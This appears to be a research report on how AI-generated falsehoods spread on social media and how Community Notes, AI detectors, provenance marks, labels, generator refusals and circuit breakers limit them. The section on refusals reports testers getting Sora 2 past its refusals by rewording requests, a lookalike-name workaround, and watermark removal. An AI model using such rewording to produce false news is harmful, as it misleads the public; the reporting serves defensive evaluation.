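According to Slaughter and colleagues, the platform's tests on individual users found that people were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a post with a note. The simple branching model shows how this could cut later reposts by 46%, because each prevented repost also prevents the reposts that would have come from it. If R is 0.5, each post leads to an average of R/(1 − R), or one, further repost in total. A note that makes everyone 30% less likely to share lowers R to 0.35, and the average falls to 0.54, a cut of 46%. The close match is partly luck, since 0.5 is only a plausible value for R.

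Notes also changed the shape of cascades. Average depth was 15.9 with notes and an estimated 16.6 without them, and structural virality fell from 6.19 to 5.95. Smaller cascades are usually shallower, so Slaughter and colleagues compared corrected posts with stand-ins that grew by the same amount after the note. The corrected posts were still shallower, but about as broad as their size would predict.

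If a note reduced everyone's sharing equally, cascades of the same size would keep about the same shape. The result suggests that notes have less effect on people who get a post directly from its author than on people who get it through a repost. Direct followers may share the author's views or feel some loyalty. Consistent with this, Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut later reposts by 56% for authors with more followers and 69% for authors with fewer. Slaughter and colleagues measured depth from inferred repost paths, which are unreliable, but they inferred them the same way for both groups.

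### Notes on altered media

Neither study separated AI-generated falsehoods from others. The closest evidence comes from Slaughter and colleagues, who found larger effects when the note's author said the media was altered, a category that also includes ordinary photo editing. Notes cut later reposts by 51% on posts with one image and 46% on posts with one video, compared with 38% on posts with only text. Chuai and colleagues also found larger effects on posts with media.

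These are only associations, but the pattern makes sense, because showing that a picture is fake can discredit the whole post, while correcting a misleading statistic often leaves room for argument. Once displayed, notes therefore probably work at least as well on AI-generated falsehoods as on others. They also seem to reduce sharing more than "AI-generated" labels, perhaps because readers learn from a note that the claim is false, not just how the picture was made.

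### Why an earlier study found no overall drop

An earlier study of the programme's expansion found no overall drop in engagement with misleading posts. That is compatible with the newer results, because most flagged posts never get a displayed note (about 15% did in Chuai and colleagues' data). If notes prevented 15% to 20% of reposts of the posts that displayed them, and had no effect on other posts, total reposts would fall by only 2% to 3%, which would be hard to detect among normal changes in engagement.

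### What an hour is worth

The rough half-life model used earlier also shows how much timing matters. With a half-life of h hours, a note that appears after t hours and cuts the remaining reposts by 62% has this effect:

share of reposts prevented = 0.62 × 2^(−t/h)

| Note appears after | Prevented if half-life is 5.75 hours | Prevented if half-life is 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 49% | 39% |
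| 6 hours | 30% | 16% |
| 12 hours | 15% | 4% |
| 18.1 hours | 7% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 0.2% |

The half-life of 5.75 hours and the median note delay of 18.1 hours come from Chuai and colleagues' data. At that half-life, showing a note after two hours instead of three prevents another 5.5% of all reposts, while showing it after 17.1 hours instead of 18.1 prevents only another 0.9%. If AI made falsehoods spread much faster, as the right-hand column assumes, a typical note would prevent almost no reposts, but existing evidence doesn't show that AI has this effect.

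Chuai and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this calculation, using their fitted model to predict reposts every 15 minutes. They estimated that notes would have prevented 53.1% of reposts if all had appeared two hours after the post. The benefit was not statistically distinguishable from zero for notes that appeared after more than 24 hours.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

In the model, a note at the median delay prevents 7% of reposts, but the measured average reduction was about twice that. One reason is that early notes raise the average by more than late notes lower it. For example, if half of notes appeared after six hours and half after 30 hours, the average delay would be 18 hours, but the notes would prevent an average of 16% of reposts.

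Posts also keep spreading for longer than the model assumes. Slaughter and colleagues divided the corrected posts into four equal groups by how soon the note appeared. In the table below, the last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Reposts still to come (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
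| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

With a half-life of 5.75 hours, only 24% of a post's reposts should be still to come after 12 hours, and 6% after 23 hours. But posts corrected between those times still had 28% of their reposts to come. These posts may have kept spreading for unusually long, which would have given people more time to notice them and write notes. The half-life also counts only reposts from the first 36 hours, so it leaves out the slowest part of the spread.

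The model's constant 62% cut is another simplification. Chuai and colleagues found that the reduction in reposts grew from 39% in the first hour after a note appeared to 68% in the twelfth. They also found that notes displayed four to eight hours after the post cut later reposts by 68%, while those displayed after 20 to 24 hours cut them by 46%. Late notes therefore have fewer reposts left to prevent and prevent a smaller share of them. The smaller share may not be due to lateness itself, because the falsehoods that are easiest to refute may also get the earliest notes.

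A very late note can draw attention to a post that people had forgotten. When notes took more than 47 hours to appear, later views were 14% higher than expected and later replies were 27% higher. Likes and reposts did not rise, so the new viewers were probably not endorsing the post.

### Do AI writers save time?

AI-written notes are rated helpful more often than human ones, but there is little evidence that they are rated faster. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, examined 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters found 18.0% of them helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The median time from note to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

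R Street's measure starts when somebody submits a note, so it can't show whether AI responds to false posts sooner. Evidence on that is mixed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports a field test in which an AI writer submitted 1,614 notes over three months. On posts that also had human notes, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI's. X's own AI writer is quicker and usually submits the first note when others also write one.

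In Miller and colleagues' data, the median post in the broadest feed for AI writers was about three hours old. If an AI wrote a note immediately and rating took six hours, the note would appear nine hours after the post. By the simple model's rough estimate, it would prevent about 21% of reposts, three times as many as a note at 18.1 hours but less than half as many as one at two hours. Even if the AI wrote the note the moment the post appeared, six hours of rating would limit the reduction in reposts to 30%.

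So far, AI has probably prevented more spread by adding notes than by speeding them up. Helpful notes have become much more common since AI writers arrived, and in June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human-written note. People might have written notes on some of those posts if AI hadn't. But R Street found that the number of human notes stayed fairly steady through March 2026, which suggests that most of the early AI notes were additional. X's AI writer accounted for 55% of all views of helpful notes, slightly more than its share of the notes themselves, so it isn't correcting only obscure posts.

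### Notes that wait for ratings

Most notes still never appear. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes had no verdict. For AI notes, the main obstacle seems to be one-sided political support rather than the shortage of raters that R Street emphasises. In the same data, only 7,040 of the roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes lacked enough ratings. X's algorithm had blocked the rest because their support came mainly from one political side.

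R Street estimates that enough ratings for those 7,040 notes would produce 6,193 more helpful ones. This assumes they would succeed about as often as the AI notes that got a verdict, 88.8% of which were helpful. But that rate leaves out the blocked notes. If we include them, only about 26% of AI notes with enough ratings succeeded. At that rate, the 7,040 notes would produce about 1,800 more helpful ones.

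A shortage of ratings does hold back many good notes, however. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows why with a formula for the main part of X's algorithm:

score = r × k/(k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is how much more helpful raters found the note, on average, than their usual ratings and viewpoints would predict. In effect, every note starts with about nine ratings of zero, so a note with fewer ratings needs a higher r. The score must normally reach 0.40, which requires an r of 0.76 for a note with ten ratings but only 0.47 for one with 50.

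Laprevotte found 529,847 undecided notes that had passed every test except this one. About a third would qualify if they got enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings because raters stop rating them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day.

Laprevotte proposes displaying a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already displayed. In a test on notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule approved notes a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did. In the simple model, a typical note would then prevent 7.8% of reposts instead of 7.0%. The rule would also increase the number of notes displayed by 39%, which would probably matter more than the time saved.

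Approving notes faster weakens the protection against manipulation that comes from waiting for ratings. In Laprevotte's tests, five cooperating accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted displayed, compared with 4.0% under X's system. But one hostile account could block only 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's system.

### What AI writers get wrong

The most common complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, the AI correctly explained where a meme character came from but failed to recognize that the post was a joke. The AI writer in the field test also sometimes took satire literally, even though it had already skipped 29% of the posts it received because people were unlikely to find them misleading.

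AI notes don't seem to contain factual errors more often than human notes. Raters in the field test criticised the two as incorrect about equally often. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the person rated the AI note higher in 54% of the rest. But raters can miss errors, so their approval doesn't prove that a note is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite research in which 97% of a sample of COVID-19 notes were judged entirely accurate, but that research predates AI note writers.

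AI note writers may have no special advantage with AI-generated falsehoods. R Street found that they marked posts as containing manipulated media three times as often as human writers, and suggests that AI is naturally good at detecting it. However, that difference shows only which posts AI writers choose and how they describe them. In the field test, raters preferred the AI's notes by a clear margin on posts about health and conspiracy theories, but barely or not at all on posts about AI-generated content. The AI in that test had no specialised tools for detecting AI-generated media.

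Errors could also become more alike as fewer systems write more of the notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them. A model that writes thousands of notes can misread the same kind of joke or rely on the same bad source in all of them. Human raters can reject those notes but can't supply the corrections the model failed to write.

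### Asking Grok

X users can also ask the chatbot Grok about a post directly, which avoids the wait for ratings. But nobody checks the answer before it appears, as when Grok played along with the video of a giant sea worm. Its answers can also appear in Community Notes. In the field test's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok as a source.

None of these studies measures how often Grok's answers are correct or whether they reduce reposts. The answers probably have little effect on reposts unless many people see them. Suppose Grok gives a correct answer ten minutes after a post appears, and the answer affects everyone who reads it as much as a note would. If 5% of the post's viewers read the answer, it would prevent about 3% of reposts, by the simple model's estimate. It would have to reach about 12% of viewers to prevent as many reposts as a note that every viewer can see after 18.1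 hours.

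## Can AI-generated falsehoods be recognised early enough to act?

Software can check a picture within seconds of its upload, long before anyone writes a note about it, so the main obstacle to recognising AI-generated falsehoods early is accuracy rather than speed. The software can inspect the picture for signs that a model made it, or read provenance data, which is information attached to or hidden in the file that shows how it was made. Inspection still makes too many mistakes to run unsupervised on every upload, and provenance data is often missing or ignored.

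### Inspecting the picture

Chrysidis and colleagues tested the first method on images that had circulated on X. They used the 10,866 CONVEX images from 2023 to 2025 that they had labelled as AI-generated. For examples of real images, they added an equal number of miscaptioned photographs from the same years. They tested three specialised detectors, which detect traces left by image generators, and three general models that can process images.

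GPT-5-mini did best, with an accuracy of 69.91%, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 55% of the AI images (its hit rate) and 15% of the real ones (its false alarm rate). All six systems caught a smaller share of newer AI images than of older ones. The hit rate of RINE, a specialised detector, fell from 74.69% in early 2023 to 39.34% in late 2025, while its false alarm rate stayed roughly level. Its overall accuracy in late 2025 was 54%.

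Detectors probably did worse on newer images because newer generators leave fewer of the traces that older detectors look for. The general models may also have seen some of the older images in training, which would make their decline look steeper than it was. The scores are probably a little low, because about 8% or 9% of the labels were wrong in a manual check. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 92%.

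Some newer models produce far fewer false alarms. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used clean portraits instead.

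| Test | System | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | RINE | 53% | 31% |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten specialised detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 1.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 1.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% |

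GPT-5.6 Sol did better than adults in their twenties on the portraits, catching 87% of the AI-generated ones, but it caught only 41% of the AI images that had circulated online. Results from clean test images can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would do on a real feed.

The low false alarm rates may also be optimistic. Yu and colleagues took their genuine photographs mainly from credited news and archive sources, while the real images in CONVEX came from posts on X, where copying and compression can degrade them. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs of the 2026 US-Iran war through five commercial detectors, one detector classified six as AI-generated. Two others, Hive and Sightengine, made no mistakes. But even a detector that wrongly flags 18% of authentic photographs would have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 15 right.

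General models also use more than the pixels. In Yu and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. Such background information helps with old fakes, but in the first hour of an event it's available only if the model can find reliable news. The models also relied on visible watermarks and captions. When the researchers cropped both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim out of 12 posts, the general models' average hit rate on those posts fell by 45 percentage points.

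Small edits to real photographs are even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited images, and in 17 cases most systems accepted both versions as real. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard had been cleared, and none of the 24 systems could tell the versions apart. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) also found that most detectors missed AI edits, including those in an image the White House posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

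### Video of disasters and wars

Detectors do worse on video. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of events such as disasters and wars. They gave nine video generators the first frame and a description of each clip, and the generators produced 16,056 fakes. Starting each fake from a real picture makes the test hard, but it is also a plausible way to make a false video of a real event.

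When set to wrongly flag 5% of the real clips, seven older-style detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would have caught 5%. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real clips accepted as real) of about 63%. Twenty human reviewers labelled 60% of the fakes as generated, but also 23% of the real clips.

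A detector called Skyra seemed to do better, with a balanced accuracy of about 69%, but it was much more likely to label a clip fake if the clip's last timestamp was exactly five seconds. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's balanced accuracy fell to about 55%.

Liang and colleagues also simulated reposting by compressing the clips again, halving their width and height, cutting them to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. The average hit rate of detectors built on general models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Few clips would go through all four changes, but compression alone lowered the hit rate to 29.9%. An early copy may therefore be easier to recognise than a later one, which is a reason to check videos at upload.

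### Why a filter flags so many real pictures

Even a fairly accurate detector makes mostly false alarms if AI images are rare. Suppose users upload a million images and 1% of them are AI-generated. (The 1% is only illustrative.) With GPT-5-mini's results on CONVEX, a filter would catch 5,500 of the 10,000 AI images but also flag about 149,000 of the 990,000 real ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

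correct share = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

In the CONVEX test, half the images were AI-generated, and 79% of GPT-5-mini's flags were correct. If only 1% of images were AI-generated and the model's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, only 3.6% of its flags would be correct.

This also explains why a detector can be more useful to a fact-checker than to a platform. Fact-checkers usually run the tool on pictures that already look suspicious, so p is much higher and a flag is more likely to be correct.

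A platform can reduce the problem by checking only posts that have started to spread. Suppose 1,000 of the million posts reach 100 reposts, and 2% of those contain AI-generated images.

| | GPT-5-mini, all uploads | Gemini 3.8 Flash, all uploads | GPT-5-mini, spreading posts | Gemini 3.8 Flash, spreading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI images caught | 5,500 | 6,000 | 11 | 12 |
| Real images flagged | 149,000 | 15,500 | 148 | 15 |
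| Flags that are correct | 3.6% | 28% | 7% | 44% |

The share of correct flags rises only because AI images are assumed to be more common among spreading posts. AI-generated media is over-represented among viral posts in CONVEX, but that comparison covers only flagged posts, so the true increase could be smaller. The change in the number of flags is more important, because a small team could look at 27 posts, or even 159, but not 154,500.

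Waiting for 100 reposts before checking a post may miss little of its spread. The average flagged post on X gets about 1,400 reposts, so 93% of them would still be to come. In the simple half-life model, such a post would reach 100 reposts after about 40 minutes. Checking would then take more time, and a false report that moves financial markets can do its damage sooner than that.

### Predicting which posts will spread

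A platform could act sooner if it could predict which posts would spread widely. Early spread alone is a weak guide. In Goel and colleagues' data from 2011 and 2012, only about 4% of the cascades that reached 100 posts went on to reach 1,000.

The branching model gives a better forecast, because it also accounts for reposts that have yet to come:

expected final reposts = n + A/(1 − R)

Here n is the number of reposts so far, A is the number of further direct reposts expected from the existing posts, and R is the average number of direct reposts each later post gets. If a post has 100 reposts and A is 50, the forecast is 200 reposts in total when R is 0.5 and 600 when R is 0.9.

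Nobody knows R in advance. If the true value is 0.9, an estimate based on 100 reposts will typically be off by about 0.09. An estimate of 0.81 gives a forecast of about 360 reposts, and an estimate of 0.99 gives 5,100. The forecast is least reliable for the most infectious posts, which are the ones a platform most wants to find. R can also change if the feed starts recommending the post or someone famous reposts it.

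An author's follower count is available before the first repost and should help predict how far a post will spread, since most large cascades get their audience from one popular account. But it gives no warning when an unknown person posts a falsehood and a celebrity picks it up later. A platform only has to rank posts well enough to decide which to check first, so its forecasts don't need to be exact. It must still check the posts, because true and false cascades of the same size look almost the same.

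### Signed records and watermarks

Provenance data avoids most of the false alarms that come from guessing how a picture was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a generator makes an image, it can attach a record that names the tool and includes a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The company behind the tool signs the record with a private digital key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the image or the record, the two no longer match.

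The signature protects the record from forgery but not from removal. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* explains that a screenshot does not copy the record, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it from the file.

A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the image or video itself. It can survive changes that remove an attached record, but only software designed to detect the pattern can find it. Many generators also write a plain, unsigned note in the file's metadata, which is even easier to remove or change.

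If a file has a valid record of being AI-generated, a model was almost certainly involved in making it. A missing record shows very little, since the generator may never have added one or somebody may have removed it. Suppose a platform reads records on 61% of AI images, and one real image in 10,000 wrongly carries one. Among a million uploads, 10,000 of them AI images, it would label 6,100 AI images and only 99 real ones. But people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to remove the record, so the platform would miss many of the images that matter most.

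Platforms can still label work as AI-generated by mistake, for example if a photographer used an AI tool for a trivial correction. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identified nine platforms that say they look for embedded signals of AI generation. It found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, where people could appeal a mistaken AI label on their own work.

### How often platforms apply labels

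Independent tests show that platforms miss a lot of AI content, even when it comes straight from a popular generator. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to several platforms. According to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database, none of them kept the record, and only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

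In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had labelled only 169 of its 516 AI-generated posts, or 33%. In March 2026, it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* tested 17 files from ten generators.

| Share of AI uploads labelled | Indicator, March 2026 | *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 |
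|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images only) | 82% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| X | – | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | – |

The tests used different generators, so the columns don't measure a trend precisely, but Instagram probably did improve. In March, Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The September test included five files from those companies, and Instagram labelled all five. But in a larger sample of posts for the same study, 40% of the Instagram labels found were visible only in the description.

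Some of the misses seem easy to fix. Fifteen of the 17 files in the September test carried machine-readable signals, but TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files and YouTube didn't label the one from Grok. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube had earlier missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, probably because Meta used a metadata field that the other three didn't read.

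These tests are close to a best case, because the researchers uploaded fresh files and did not try to remove the signals. *Drowning in AI Slop* also examined 400 posts found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and politics. Experts identified 43 as deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated media that could pass for authentic. Platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43 (33%). With so few posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, but even 48% is below the 61% of test uploads that platforms labelled.

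People can also check a file themselves, though the tools are incomplete. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS, examined 13 AI companies in August 2026. Seven appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. A user who doesn't know which company's model made a picture may have to try several detectors, and a negative result from all of them wouldn't show that the picture is real.

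### Labels that stay behind

A label on one platform doesn't protect people who see the same clip on another. On 26 September 2026, a TikTok account posted a video, labelled "Contains AI-generated media", of a plane spinning wildly on a wet runway. Two days later, an X account posted it as a real accident. Lead Stories published *FAKE Video Shows Airplane Spinning Wildly On Runway Accident* (2026) the next day.

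A clip of a giant wave engulfing a ship was on Instagram with an AI label by 14 March 2026. On 5 October, an X account posted it without a label, as if it showed the kind of sea medieval sailors crossed. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) corrected it three days later.

In both cases, the video had been publicly identified as AI-generated before the misleading post appeared on X. In principle, X could have labelled the clips immediately without any new detection, provided that a record of their origin had survived in the file or X had a way to match them with the labelled copies on the other platform.

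Records showing that a file was made with AI are often lost when the file is uploaded to a platform and downloaded again. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that most of the original signals in its test files had gone after this process, although Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still recognise some files. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its AI label to the downloaded copy. Even a surviving record may not help if the next platform ignores it. X labelled neither of the two test files from CapCut, an editing app made by TikTok's owner, although both had signed records.

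### "Made by AI" doesn't mean "false"

Even a perfect AI detector would be a poor way to identify false news, because much AI content is harmless. *Drowning in AI Slop* examined 500 posts, including 100 found with AI-related search terms. Experts judged 177 of the 500 to be at least partly generated or manipulated, but only 75 of these qualified as deepfakes. Many of the others were infographics, illustrations or scenes that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

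The base-rate problem is worse when the aim is to find falsehoods, because not every AI image accompanies a false claim. With Gemini 3.8 Flash's results, the filter would flag 6,000 AI images and 15,500 real ones in a million uploads. If one in ten of those AI images accompanied a false claim, 600 of the 21,500 flagged images, or fewer than 3%, would be AI-generated falsehoods.

The filter would also miss most misleading pictures, because miscaptioned media is much more common than AI-generated media. About 16% of the image entries in CONVEX are AI-generated, so a detector that caught 60% of those would find about 10% of all misleading images. It would correctly classify most of the miscaptioned images as real, and some readers might take that as evidence for the claim.

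Knowing that AI made a picture is most useful when the claim depends on the picture being a photograph, as with the spinning plane. If someone uses an AI illustration for an accurate story about a flood, knowing that AI made it doesn't show whether the story is true.

To catch miscaptioned media, a checker needs to know where and when it was recorded. C2PA records could help, because cameras can also sign them to show that a photograph is authentic. But a photograph of a ten-year-old flood is unlikely to have one, so the best check is still to search for earlier copies.

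## Where in the chain should safeguards sit?

The earlier a safeguard acts, the more spread it can prevent, but the less anyone knows about whether the claim is false. A company that runs an image generator can act before the picture exists, while a fact-checker usually acts after thousands of people have shared it. Payment is an exception because a platform can still withhold money after a post has finished spreading.

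### Refusing to make it

In tests, AI image and video generators have produced most of the false news that people requested, while voice assistants have refused at least half of it. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) gave the video generator Sora 2 20 false claims that had recently spread online, and it made videos for 11 on the first attempt. The testers then reworded the nine refused requests up to twice, for example by changing "ICE agent" to "immigration official". Sora 2 made videos for five of them, which cut the refusal rate from 45% to 20%.

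| Tool | Date of test | False claims produced |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (video) | October 2025 | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro (images) | Late 2025 | 100% (30 of 30) |
| ChatGPT Voice (audio) | February 2026 | 45% |
| Gemini Live (audio) | February 2026 | 50% |
| Alexa+ (audio) | February 2026 | 0% |
| OpenAI's newer image generator | October 2026 | 80% |

All of these results come from NewsGuard. The last is from its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), which tested OpenAI's image generator with false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections. The tests used different claims, so the table can't show a trend. They were also small. Sora's used 20 requests, so its true rate could be from about 58% to 92%.

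Repeating the same test is a better way to measure change. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested six image generators in spring and again in October 2026. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) also reports that users could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular models.

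Refusing to generate false news is difficult because a request rarely shows that the claim is false. A filter can block a politician's name, but a request for a video of an unnamed official signing a secret agreement could be for a drama. Access to current news might help. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, suggest that this access explains why Alexa+ declined every false claim in the audio test. But a comparison of three products can't separate the effect of access to news from that of general caution.

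Companies can at least fix a gap once they know about it. Sora blocked requests that named President Zelenskyy, but on 10 October 2025 it made videos of a lookalike when the testers asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed five days later.

People can also switch tools. Suppose six generators each refused 80% of requests for false news, four times Sora's final rate. If their refusals were independent, someone who tried all six would still get at least one to comply 74% of the time. The refusals would probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but a model run on a personal computer may not refuse anything. Stricter refusals would also block more satire and honest illustration, and they would not prevent the use of miscaptioned photographs.

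A company may learn more from an account's history than from one request. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and try to place almost 100 fabricated stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Seven biographies and dozens of articles look like a campaign, even though a single request for a reporter's biography looks innocent. However, legitimate outlets had already published some of the material before OpenAI's announcement.

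### Marking it as AI-generated

Several governments now require marks on AI-generated content. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks on its output, including text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. The platform labelling tests from March and September 2026 therefore came too early to show what the rule will achieve.

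People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly by the time somebody first sees them. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

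A label at first exposure is in place before a fake spreads, whereas a correction comes after the spread has begun. But the labelling duty doesn't cover personal use, so someone who posts a fake plane accident for fun doesn't have to label it. The European Commission gives the example of someone who generates deepfakes and shares them on social media. The exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity, which seems to bring creators whom a platform pays for such posts under the duty.

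Article 50 places these duties on AI providers and professional users, while China and India also require platforms to act. China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels and hidden marks in a file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and label any content that carries them. India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026. According to BestMediaInfo's *Govt notifies AI content rules*, social media companies must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and use tools to verify the answer.

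California's AI Transparency Act has required large AI providers to include hidden disclosures and offer free detection tools since August 2026. A 2025 amendment requires large platforms, starting in January 2027, to show users any provenance data they find.

A check at upload adds no delay, but it relies on marks and detectors that miss a lot. Honest users will declare their AI content, but people who want to deceive can lie or remove the mark. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed Sora's visible watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool. Fake videos can often deceive people even with the watermark in place. Rubinson and Chomnalez also identified three Sora videos of police supposedly confronting protesters that had millions of views with the watermark still visible, and many users seemed to believe them.

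### Slowing a post while someone checks it

Platforms can slow a fast-spreading post before anyone knows whether it is true. They can stop recommending it, add a step before people can share it, or cap its reposts until a moderator reviews it. Researchers often call these temporary limits "circuit breakers".

The best-known estimates come from *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. In the model, posts by accounts with more followers cause more new posts, and interest fades over time. The researchers then simulated the same bursts with various safeguards.

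| Simulated safeguard | Reduction in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all matching posts after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all matching posts after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Lower "virality" by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that make everyone share 10% less | 26.4% |
| Prompts that make everyone share 20% less | 40.3% |
| Ban verified accounts after three incidents | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
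| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

The removal figures mostly reflect how much of a post's spread remains when it is taken down. With the 6.25-hour half-life measured on X, 95% of a post's reposts are still to come after 30 minutes and 64% after four hours.

The circuit-breaker figure is harder to interpret because its 10% cut measures something different from the 10% cut for prompts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated prompts by reducing every user's following, but simulated the circuit breaker by reducing a hidden parameter of the model. A 10% reduction in that parameter evidently has a much larger effect than 10% less sharing, since the circuit breaker prevented more spread despite starting four hours later.

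The simple branching model gives a lower estimate. If 55.6% of posts are still to come after four hours, cutting R by 10% at that point prevents about 10% of all posts when R is 0.5 and 29% when R is 0.9. To prevent 45% of posts, a platform would probably have to reduce sharing by much more than 10%.

The result for the modest combination also says little about circuit breakers. It applies them to only 5% of content, so they can account for roughly five of the 53 percentage points at most. Nearly all the rest must come from the 10% reduction in everyone's sharing and from account bans. In the separate simulations, the prompts left 74% of posts, keeping the accounts Twitter had already removed off the platform left 70%, and the three-incident rule left 87%. Multiplying these gives a reduction of about 55%, close to the combined result, so there is little sign that the measures strengthen one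 another. (The 70% is uncertain, because the paper reports a 30% reduction with a credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%, which doesn't contain it.)

*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) gives 10% as an estimate, based on experiments, of how much a platform can reduce everyone's sharing of false news, and 40% as an optimistic upper limit. It also notes that the effect of prompts may fade. Companies' own figures suggest that friction can reduce sharing in practice. Around the 2020 US election, Twitter encouraged users to add a comment before retweeting, which it said reduced the total number of retweets and quote tweets by 20%. WhatsApp said in 2020 that limiting the forwarding of much-forwarded messages to one chat at a time cut such forwards by 70%. Neither figure separates false news from other content.

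### How many posts would need checking?

A cap on fast-growing posts works only if someone can check them quickly. The Facebook study also simulated a rule that stopped posts at a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approved them. It concluded that reviewing every post that reached 100 engagements might be too burdensome at scale.

A higher threshold for review would make the work manageable. In Goel and colleagues' data, about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts and one in 100,000 reached 1,000. If users published 100 million original posts a day and these spread at the same rates, a threshold of 100 posts would trigger about 25,000 reviews a day, while a threshold of 1,000 would trigger about 1,000. At five minutes per review, the daily workload would fall from about 2,080 hours to about 83.

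| Threshold | Posts to review each day | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 posts in the cascade | 25,000 | 260 |
| 1,000 posts in the cascade | 1,000 | 10 |

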